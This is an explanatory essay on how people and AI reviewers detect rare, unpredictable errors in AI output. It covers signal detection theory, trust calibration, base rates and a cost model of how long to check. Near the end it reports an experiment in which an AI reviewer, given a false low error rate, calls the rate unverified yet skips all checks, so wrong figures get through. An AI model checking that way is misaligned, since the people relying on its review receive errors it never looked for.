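# Detecting rare and unpredictable errors in AI outputs: trust, calibration and the limits of human checking

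## What rare, unpredictable errors are and how their detection is measured

Many people now use AI assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to requests) to summarise documents, answer questions and draft code. Most of what these assistants produce on routine tasks is correct, but some of their output is wrong, and the user often has to find the errors. Suppose a reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before anyone uses it, has to check 500 AI-written summaries of company accounts, ten of which contain a wrong figure. The ten share no industry, length or place in the pile, and they read as smoothly as the other 490.

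The error rate is the share of an assistant's outputs that are wrong on a stated kind of task, here 10 in 500, or 2%. Suppose the reviewer objects to 6 of the 10 wrong summaries and to 49 of the 490 correct ones. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, is then 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or flags, is 10%. The four wrong summaries that pass review and go out are called escaped errors. The escape rate is the error rate times the share of errors missed, which is 2% × 40%, or 0.8% of all summaries.

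People who rely on the summaries are affected only by the escape rate, which can improve even as the reviewer gets worse. If a better assistant halves the error rate to 1% and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, the escape rate falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. If the detection rate drops to 10%, the escape rate rises to 0.9%, so more errors reach readers even though the assistant makes fewer. Both the detection rate and the escape rate therefore need to be measured.

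An error is unpredictable if the user cannot foresee it from the type of task or the look of the output. If all ten wrong figures had come from foreign-currency accounts, the reviewer could have rechecked those accounts and skimmed the rest. Predictability depends on what the user knows, so an engineer with access to the assistant's logs might find a pattern that the reviewer cannot see. An error can be hard to spot even when its consequences are not subtle. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, an Axios news report from May 2026, contrasts obvious fabrications, which users catch easily, with plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, which they miss.

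### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for describing how well someone finds such errors. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain, it began in the study of the limits of the senses, and it applies to any decision about whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain. In a review of AI outputs the signal is an error. Each decision falls into one of four cells:

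| | Summary is wrong (10) | Summary is correct (490) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | Hit: 6 | False alarm: 49 |
| Reviewer accepts | Miss: 4 | Correct acceptance: 441 |

The theory assumes that every summary arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Correct summaries arouse a little, because of an odd rounding or an unfamiliar company name. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves on a single scale of suspicion. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures how well the reviewer tells wrong summaries from correct ones. The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer objects, and it measures how readily they object, whether or not the summary is correct.

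Both quantities follow from the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The usual formulas, which *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception and mental imagery, also uses, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and c is 0.51. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object. Some studies of AI advice count acceptance as the "yes" response, which reverses the sign of c.

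Other reviewers could face the same 500 summaries with quite different results:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct summaries rejected (of 490) | Decisions that are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (the case above) | 6 | 49 | 89.4% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Strict | 9 | 196 | 60.6% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Accepts everything unread | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | none | none |

The lenient and the strict reviewer tell right from wrong equally well, but the strict one objects on weaker evidence and so catches three more errors and raises 147 more false alarms. To catch nine errors with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, a reviewer would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6. Raising sensitivity takes better evidence, such as the original accounts to compare with the summary; shifting the criterion doesn't change it. A reviewer who reads only the summary may have no evidence, since a wrong figure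 can look identical to a right one. The two curves then coincide, d′ is zero, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors also rejects 60% of what is correct.

Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, because the reviewer who accepts everything unread has the best score in the table but misses all ten errors.

Several researchers have applied this framework to the supervision of AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it for the detection of both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues to a problem, which can succeed only if the reviewer is able to notice them. A model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that the best criterion depends on how accurate the person and the AI are relative to each other. A neutral criterion works best when they are about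 equally accurate, and one that accepts advice more readily works better when the AI is more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two designs of decision aid and argues that studies reporting only accuracy, or only how often people agree with the AI, can miss a change in the criterion. Domain experts in that comparison showed such shifts too.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The experiment tested AI reviewers, which are AI models that check another model's work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and customer reviews that exposed the fault were always visible. Some recommendations came with an account of the recommender's own checks, and the researchers varied how detailed it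 was. Across 4,551 judgments, the detection rate barely changed, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, however, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Judged by the detection rate alone, supervision would have looked nearly perfect. Because the evidence was always in view, the result is little guide to how well people find concealed errors.

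The same two numbers help to explain why a reviewer catches fewer errors than before. Either lower sensitivity or a more reluctant criterion could be the cause. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that lower sensitivity raises the false-alarm rate, while a more reluctant criterion lowers it. But if the reviewer already accepted nearly everything an assistant wrote, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall and the two causes look alike.

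Rarity also limits the precision of any measurement. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so a single pass through 500 summaries is not enough to tell a poor reviewer from a good one. Experimenters can get a more precise estimate by planting more errors. Chen and colleagues, for example, made half of their recommendations wrong. But errors are then no longer rare, so the task differs from the one reviewers face at work.

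### Trust and reliance

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty before AI assistants existed, in industrial process plants where computers controlled the machinery and operators watched. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including the job of noticing when the automatic system goes wrong. Drawing on vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare signals, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

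She also described a problem that closer attention would not solve. Plant managers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

A reviewer of written summaries has the advantage that the text doesn't change and the source is usually available, so checking every figure is possible, though it takes time. But errors are harder to notice. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and a wrong figure in a fluent sentence is not obvious.

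In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people mishandle automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occurred because the people who set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Errors are also rare among the 500 summaries, so 49 of the lenient reviewer's 55 objections are mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%.

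Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connected these behaviours to trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of using what the machine produces. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, and a reviewer with a deadline may pass summaries without much trusting them.

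Measures of people's attitudes towards automation can mislead about how well they detect its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. One explanation they suggest for further study is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

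Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capability. (For an AI model, calibration means agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust has good resolution when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. It has high specificity when it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system at a particular moment, rather than of the whole system over the long run.

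A reviewer who believes that the assistant is right 98% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in it but still doesn't know which ten summaries to reject. Specificity would help if the errors were concentrated in one function or period, but here they are not. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard than calibrated trust because it means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, as in the four misses in the first table. The 49 false alarms are the opposite failure, in which the reviewer rejects correct outputs.

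### Error rates of current assistants

The 2% in the example is an assumption. Measured rates in 2026 vary widely with the task and with what the tester counts as an error. In the restaurant experiment, an error was a wrong verdict on a recommendation. The most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations even with no account of checking attached. Half of all recommendations were correct, so at least 29% of its verdicts in that condition were wrong. Longer accounts barely affected the study's two frontier models.

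A larger test covered Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. The AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the error rate, meaning the share of answers that were wrong, fell from 15% in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model produced the answers, to 9% in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

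Oumi also found that about half of the Overviews contained unsupported facts, which can happen even when the answer is right. This much higher figure is the relevant one for someone who must cite a source for the answer, although the 9% is enough for someone who needs only the answer itself. Counting false statements also misses omissions. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

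Google says the Oumi study has "serious holes". The SimpleQA questions are certainly not a random sample of what people search for, and this matters most for the larger claims built on the result. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports a daily total that is right only if AI Overviews answer ordinary searches wrongly about as often as they did the test questions.

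That objection applies less to the comparison between the two Gemini versions, because both answered questions from the same benchmark. The Decoder reports that the linked sources did not confirm 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable through their links fell from about 54% to about 40%, even though wrong answers became rarer.

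## Why an assistant that is usually right is harder to supervise than one that is always wrong

An assistant that was wrong every time would be useless for most purposes but easy to supervise, because the user could apply one rule to everything it produced without reading any of it. An assistant that is right 98% of the time is far more useful, but no single rule works for it. Accepting everything lets the errors through and rejecting everything throws away the correct work, so someone has to check each output. Checking gets harder in several ways as errors get rarer, though the finished work doesn't necessarily get worse, because the assistant is also making fewer errors.

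### Information in right and wrong answers

When the correct answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, a user who doesn't know it lacks one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. An assistant that is always right supplies that bit, and so does one that is always wrong, provided the user knows this, because reversing each answer gives the correct one. An assistant that answers at random supplies no information.

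Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, distinguishes distortion, which changes a signal in a fixed way, from noise, which changes it by chance. A receiver can undo distortion by reversing the change, as long as no two messages come out the same, but can't do this with noise. In these terms, an always-wrong assistant distorts the answer. A usually right one adds noise to it, so its supervisor can't correct the errors by reversing a fixed change.

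In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It transmits 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the ten expected errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. An observer who could see both ends of the line would have to send the missing 81 bits each second for the receiver to correct nearly all the errors. The observer would only need to send the errors' positions, since a binary digit known to be wrong has just one alternative.

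For a yes/no assistant with error rate p, the information per answer is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Error rate | Information per answer | What the user can do without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | Reverse every answer |
| 50% | 0 bits | Ignore every answer |
| 2% | 0.86 bits | Accept every answer, errors included |
| 0% | 1 bit | Accept every answer |

An assistant that left 2% of the questions blank and answered the rest correctly would supply 0.98 bits per answer. It would fail as often as the assistant with the 2% error rate, but a hidden error loses about seven times as much information as a blank.

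On open questions, the user cannot work out the right answer from a wrong one. If a question has 50 equally likely answers, learning that one of them is wrong provides about 0.03 of the 5.6 bits of information needed to identify the right one. The user can still discard everything an always-wrong assistant writes without reading it, so supervision takes no effort, although the user then has to do the work.

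A source that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has to be checked case by case, and each error becomes harder to find as the source improves. Locating an error takes 4.7 bits of information on average at a 10% error rate and 8.1 bits at 1%, because the reviewer has to single it out from more correct answers. This happens even though the uncertainty about each answer falls from 0.47 bits to 0.08 bits.

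### Outputs checked per error found

The rarer errors are, the longer a reviewer takes to find one. At a 10% error rate, a reviewer checks 10 outputs on average to find one error, and at 1% they check 100. If each check takes three minutes, finding one error takes half an hour at the 10% rate and five hours at the 1% rate. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error they see. If they recognise only 80% of errors, finding one at a 1% error rate takes 125 checks on average, and if they recognise 60%, it takes about 167.

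Some reviewers wait much longer than others for their first error. At a 1% error rate, about half encounter one within 69 outputs, but one in twenty still has not encountered one after 298. At three minutes a check, that is almost 15 hours of work.

Checking a single output doesn't get easier just because errors are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical analysis of institutions that have to review a growing volume of AI-assisted submissions, contrasts AI text with a thermometer. Someone reading a thermometer knows that the number is a temperature and can compare it with an external standard, whereas a reader of AI text must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference, gives an opinion or makes a calculation, since each calls for a different test. According to Naito, this sorting takes as much work with an accurate model as with a poor one.

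Naito also cites error rates for clinical summaries written by language models, with invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer would go through about 68 cases for each invention and 29 for each omission. Omissions are more frequent but take more work to find, because nothing in the summary shows where a fact is missing and the reviewer has to read the patient's record.

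### Base rates and mistaken objections

A reviewer who works through all those outputs will also object to some that are correct. How often an objection is right depends on the reviewer's skill and on the error rate, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. With error rate p, detection rate H and false-alarm rate F,

share of objections that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

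Consider a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% who checks 1,000 outputs from each of four assistants:

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. With the worst assistant, about three in four of their objections are right. With the best, they object 107 times, check the source each time, and find that the assistant was right in 99 cases, so objecting comes to feel like a mistake.

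Catching more errors would barely change that experience. At a 1% error rate, detecting every error would raise the share of objections that are correct from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 45%. The effect is stronger when the target is rarer. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Without false alarms, every positive result would be genuine, but one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people reduces that share to 4.9%. Lowering the test's detection rate from 100% to 90% then reduces it only to 4.5%.

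Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even if the software catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it gives a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false. Axelsson believed that alarms this unreliable would soon "teach" the security officer to ignore them, though he had no data on how officers behaved.

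Unlike Axelsson's security officer, a reviewer of AI outputs raises the alarms personally, and can reduce false alarms by objecting only when they are more certain. They would then miss more errors, and signal detection theory can be used to estimate how many. A detection rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer with that sensitivity would have to lower their false-alarm rate to about 0.25% for half of their objections to be right. Their detection rate would then fall to about 25%, even though they could tell right from wrong as well as before. In laboratory experiments, people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

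Becoming more selective about objecting isn't necessarily the right response. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer raises about 12 false alarms for each error caught, so objecting is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless objection. That is plausible when the assistant calculates a drug dose, but doubtful when it calculates a restaurant tip. But the reviewer feels the burden of every false alarm immediately, while a missed error often harms someone else weeks later.

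### Learning from a clean record

A user first has to find out that the assistant makes errors at all. If it is always wrong, a handful of answers is enough to show this. With a 30% error rate, the chance of ten correct outputs in a row is under 3%. With a 2% error rate, the chance of 50 correct outputs in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so more than a third of users would see no error in their first 50 outputs and could not tell the assistant from a perfect one by experience alone.

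Even that figure is right only if users notice every error. If they notice 60% of errors, 55% of users will have noticed none after 50 outputs. A user who reads nothing closely will notice no errors, however bad the assistant is.

A clean record puts an upper limit on an assistant's error rate, which the rule of three estimates. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the record, which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. After 50 correct outputs, the user can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 6%. If the user notices only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 10%.

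Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule, which he credited to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. He applied it to well-known reports on keyhole operations, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the number of patients in the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. He thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to rely on one such series to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix.

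By the same calculation, a user has to check many drafts before trusting an assistant without checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) considers a user who wants to stop checking once the error rate is below 0.85%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the user has to check 352 drafts thoroughly, all on the same kind of task, and find no errors. If the provider then replaces the model, the user has to start again, because the old drafts are evidence about a different system.

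The upper limit from the rule of three can also easily lead people to overestimate the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use such limits out of caution may go wrong when they rely on them in later predictions or decisions. Fifty correct outputs give an upper limit of 6%, but they do not make an error rate that high likely. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible error rate as equally plausible at the start, puts the chance that the next output is wrong at 1 in 52, or about 2%. A user who knows how often similar assistants fail on similar tasks should start from that knowledge instead.

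### Predictable and unpredictable errors

Two hypothetical assistants each get 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. One errs only in the 50 outputs that involve a date, and its user knows this. The other's errors could be in any of the 1,000.

| | Errs only on dates | Errs anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that need a check | 50 | 1,000 |
| Error rate among those outputs | 40% | 2% |
| Thorough checks per error found | 2.5 | 50 |
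| Errors left after 50 thorough checks | 0 | 19 on average |
| Share of objections that are right (80% detection, 10% false alarms) | 84% | 14% |

The two assistants have the same error rate, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank them equally. Yet the first needs only a twentieth as much checking, and its reviewer is usually right to object. If the first assistant got every date wrong, it would be an always-wrong assistant on that one narrow task, and the user could fill in the dates by hand instead of checking them. An always-wrong assistant is easy to supervise only because the user knows where its errors are.

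Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), compares two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system's errors may have been easier to pick out, but the figures don't establish that as the cause.

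The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative draws a practical lesson from the work of Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school. It says current AI tools tend to fail "rarely, but unpredictably", and organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to focus their oversight. Bastani and Cachon's own argument is about the cost of paying people to stay vigilant as errors become rarer.

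Users have to find a pattern in the errors before they can target their checking, and this is slow when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a user who notices every error will have seen three, on average, after 150 outputs. If all three involved dates, the pattern may be obvious. But three unrelated errors will often share some feature by chance, and a user who concentrates on outputs with that feature will neglect the others.

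People's expectations can also mislead them about which outputs to check. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies the hypothesis that people rely too much on how hard a task is for humans when they predict how well an AI will do it. In one well-known case, a language model failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", a task that is easy for people. A user who checked only the answers to difficult-looking questions would have missed that error.

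Developers also cannot give users a complete list of weak spots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is impossible for AI agents by design, since their value lies in handling tasks that nobody has spelled out step by step. Testing many-step behaviour is also much more expensive than testing single answers. The argument is strongest for open-ended work. Partial lists may still be possible for narrow, repeated tasks, such as handling the dates in a standard form, where checking a few hundred outputs could reveal a weakness.

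### Whether the final result gets worse

These difficulties all affect the detection rate, but the people who use the finished work depend on the escape rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper on paying people to check AI output, bases its model on the same measure.

Suppose a new assistant lowers the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer, who used to miss 30% of errors, now misses 80%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 3% to 0.8%, so the finished work contains fewer than a third as many errors even though the reviewer has become much worse at catching them.

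There is a general limit behind this example. A reviewer cannot miss more than all the errors, so inattention can never push the escape rate above the error rate. Once the new error rate is below the old escape rate, no loss of attention can undo the gain. Between the two, the outcome depends on how far attention falls. For a team whose old escape rate was 3%:

| New error rate | Share of errors the reviewer can miss before results get worse |
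|---|---|
| 8% | 38% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 4% | 75% |
| 3% or lower | All of them |

Modest improvements in accuracy are therefore riskier than large ones, especially for teams that check well. If a team catches 95% of the errors from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, it misses errors in 0.5% of outputs. A new assistant that is wrong 1% of the time makes a tenth as many errors, but if the team relaxes and catches only 40% of them, the share of outputs with missed errors rises to 0.6%.

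The test can be applied to Oumi's figures for Google's AI Overviews, whose error rate on a set of factual questions fell from 15% to 9%. If readers caught fewer than 40% of the errors before the change, they believed wrong answers to more than 9% of the questions, so they would believe fewer wrong answers after it even if they caught no errors at all. If they caught more than 40% before, they could believe more wrong answers afterwards by checking less carefully. Oumi didn't measure how many errors readers caught, so its figures can't show which case applies.

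The limit holds only if reviewers never introduce errors. Someone who acts on a false alarm may replace a correct output with a wrong one. In the 1% row of the Bayes table, the reviewer catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms. If one in ten false alarms led to a wrong "correction", the review would remove 8 errors and add about 10.

It also assumes that the person only checks the AI's work. When people and AI produce the work together, people may contribute less. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), workers put in less effort as the AI becomes more proficient, and when the AI is unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI adds. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that whether a better AI improves the joint result depends on how workers misjudge its capability and shift their effort. Both papers are theoretical and show that such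 losses are possible, but not how common they are.

A lower escape rate can also go together with greater total harm, which is the product of four quantities:

total harm = number of outputs × error rate × share missed × average cost of an escaped error

In the example above, the share of outputs with a missed error fell from 3% to 0.8%, a factor of 3.75. Total harm still rises if the number of outputs times the average harm per missed error grows by more than that. Doubling both would be enough, since it multiplies their product by four.

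Wider use is the easiest of these to document. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps to write them, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Growth on this scale is plausible. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calls the agency's system more dangerous, which is fair if what matters is the total number of harmful approvals. But useful approvals would also increase, and each approval would carry less risk.

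More volume can lower the detection rate too, if the number of reviewers doesn't grow with it. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and a smaller share of those patents were valid. An institution may not notice such a decline, because it counts only the errors it catches. If 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors and the detection rate drops from 60% to 20%, reviewers catch 4 errors instead of 12, so the assistant appears to have improved even though the number of missed errors has doubled from 8 to 16.

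Higher stakes have the same effect as higher volume. A team that has used an assistant for meeting notes without trouble may start using it for contracts, where one wrong figure does far more damage. The escape rate could stay at 0.8% while the harm per error grew tenfold.

Errors within the same task can also become more serious on average if an improvement removes mainly the trivial ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Ninety of the errors take a minute each to fix if the reviewer misses them, and ten take 50 minutes each. A reviewer who misses 30% of both kinds lets through 27 trivial errors and 3 serious ones, which take 177 minutes to fix. A new assistant makes only the ten serious errors, but the reviewer now misses 80% of them, and the 8 that get through take 400 minutes to fix. The share of outputs with a missed error has fallen from 3% to 0.8%, while the repair time has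 more than doubled. The guarantee against inattention fails here because the rate of serious errors did not improve, so it has to be applied separately to each kind of error that matters.

Lijo proposes a way to weigh escaped errors against the time an assistant saves, compared with doing the work unaided. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional escaped errors per task gives the break-even time for dealing with one escaped error. An assistant that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

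## Why a rational reviewer checks less as the assistant improves

Even a diligent, unbiased reviewer has reason to check less as an assistant improves. The value of a minute of checking is the chance of finding an error in that minute multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent. As errors become rarer, that chance falls, but a minute of checking takes as much effort as before. Several researchers have modelled reviewers who weigh this value against the effort correctly. In their models, reviewers put in less effort as the assistant improves, but whether the finished work gets worse depends on how they find errors and who bears the harm from the errors they miss.

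### The best moment to stop checking

Lijo, an independent researcher, published a model of checking time in an October 2026 preprint. It builds on search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The model uses five quantities:

- p is the error rate, the chance that a draft contains an error that matters (the model allows at most one per draft).
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
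- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, often to somebody else. (Here c is a cost, not the criterion of signal detection theory.)

Someone who searches steadily, with no better idea of where to look, finds an existing error within V minutes with probability

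s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, the first five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors, and every further five minutes catch 63% of those that remain. The expected cost of a draft in minutes is the checking time plus the cost of any error, repaired or escaped:

V + p × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Finding an error saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is p × e^(−V/κ), and the next minute uncovers it with a chance of about 1/κ. That minute is therefore worth p × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ minutes. The reviewer should stop when this value has fallen to one minute, which gives the best checking time:

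V* = κ × ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold p† is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error wastes 600, so p† is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escape rate | Total cost per draft |
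|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

The escape rate stays the same from the first row to the fourth, although the error rate falls by a factor of 30. The reviewer always stops when the chance of a remaining error has dropped to 0.85%, which takes longer with a worse assistant. Cutting the assistant's error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished drafts contain as many errors as before. They contain fewer errors only once the assistant's error rate is below the threshold, where the reviewer doesn't check at all.

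This reviewer's detection rate falls from 92% to 15%, but the drop is not a sign of negligence, because the total cost per draft falls by two thirds and checking longer would raise it.

To reduce escaped errors, an organisation has to lower the threshold, the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. Halving the time it takes to find an error, for example by linking each figure to its source, would lower the threshold to 0.42%. If finding an error took 30 minutes, the threshold would be 5.1%, and a rational reviewer would not check an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time.

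Checking also limits how much time an assistant can save. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to grade an AI's version. If reviewing takes as long as grading and someone reviews every output, even an instant and flawless assistant can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster. Any further gain requires quicker or fewer checks.

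### What a wrong belief about the error rate costs

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose it is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. They check each draft for less than a minute and save about 12 minutes of checking and repairs. But the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds about 46 minutes of later losses per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as their estimate is still above the threshold.

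Trusting the assistant too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. In the example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes per draft, because the extra checking wastes time but also catches some errors. A manager who only times the work would still prefer the over-trusting reviewer, who is faster.

A reviewer needs the 352 error-free drafts mentioned in the previous section to show that the error rate is below the threshold before they stop checking. Many good assistants would fail that test. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of passing. A reviewer who stops checking also can no longer tell if the assistant later gets worse.

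Lijo tested two predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5: that checking increases with the error rate, and that over-trust makes work faster and worse. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions set a lookup at 3 minutes and a missed error at 600 minutes, so a complete check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

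In 120 reviews with the true error rate stated, the AI reviewer checked more when the rate was higher, but not gradually, as the formula implies. It made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews. At a stated rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it always made all nine.

Lijo then gave the reviewer model 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, but told it the error rate was 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it received the same briefs with the true rate, no errors escaped. Per brief, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors, based on the time values in the instructions. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model called the rate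 unverified and then looked up nothing.

The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the planted error, so the false rate affected how much it checked and not how well it judged what it found. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people. It tested a single model with the costs written into its instructions, so it partly measures how well that model follows instructions. It also can't test whether the escape rate stays constant, because a complete check of nine figures leaves no errors to miss. Lijo fixed the hypotheses in advance, though not with an outside registry, and discloses that Claude helped run the experiment and write the paper.

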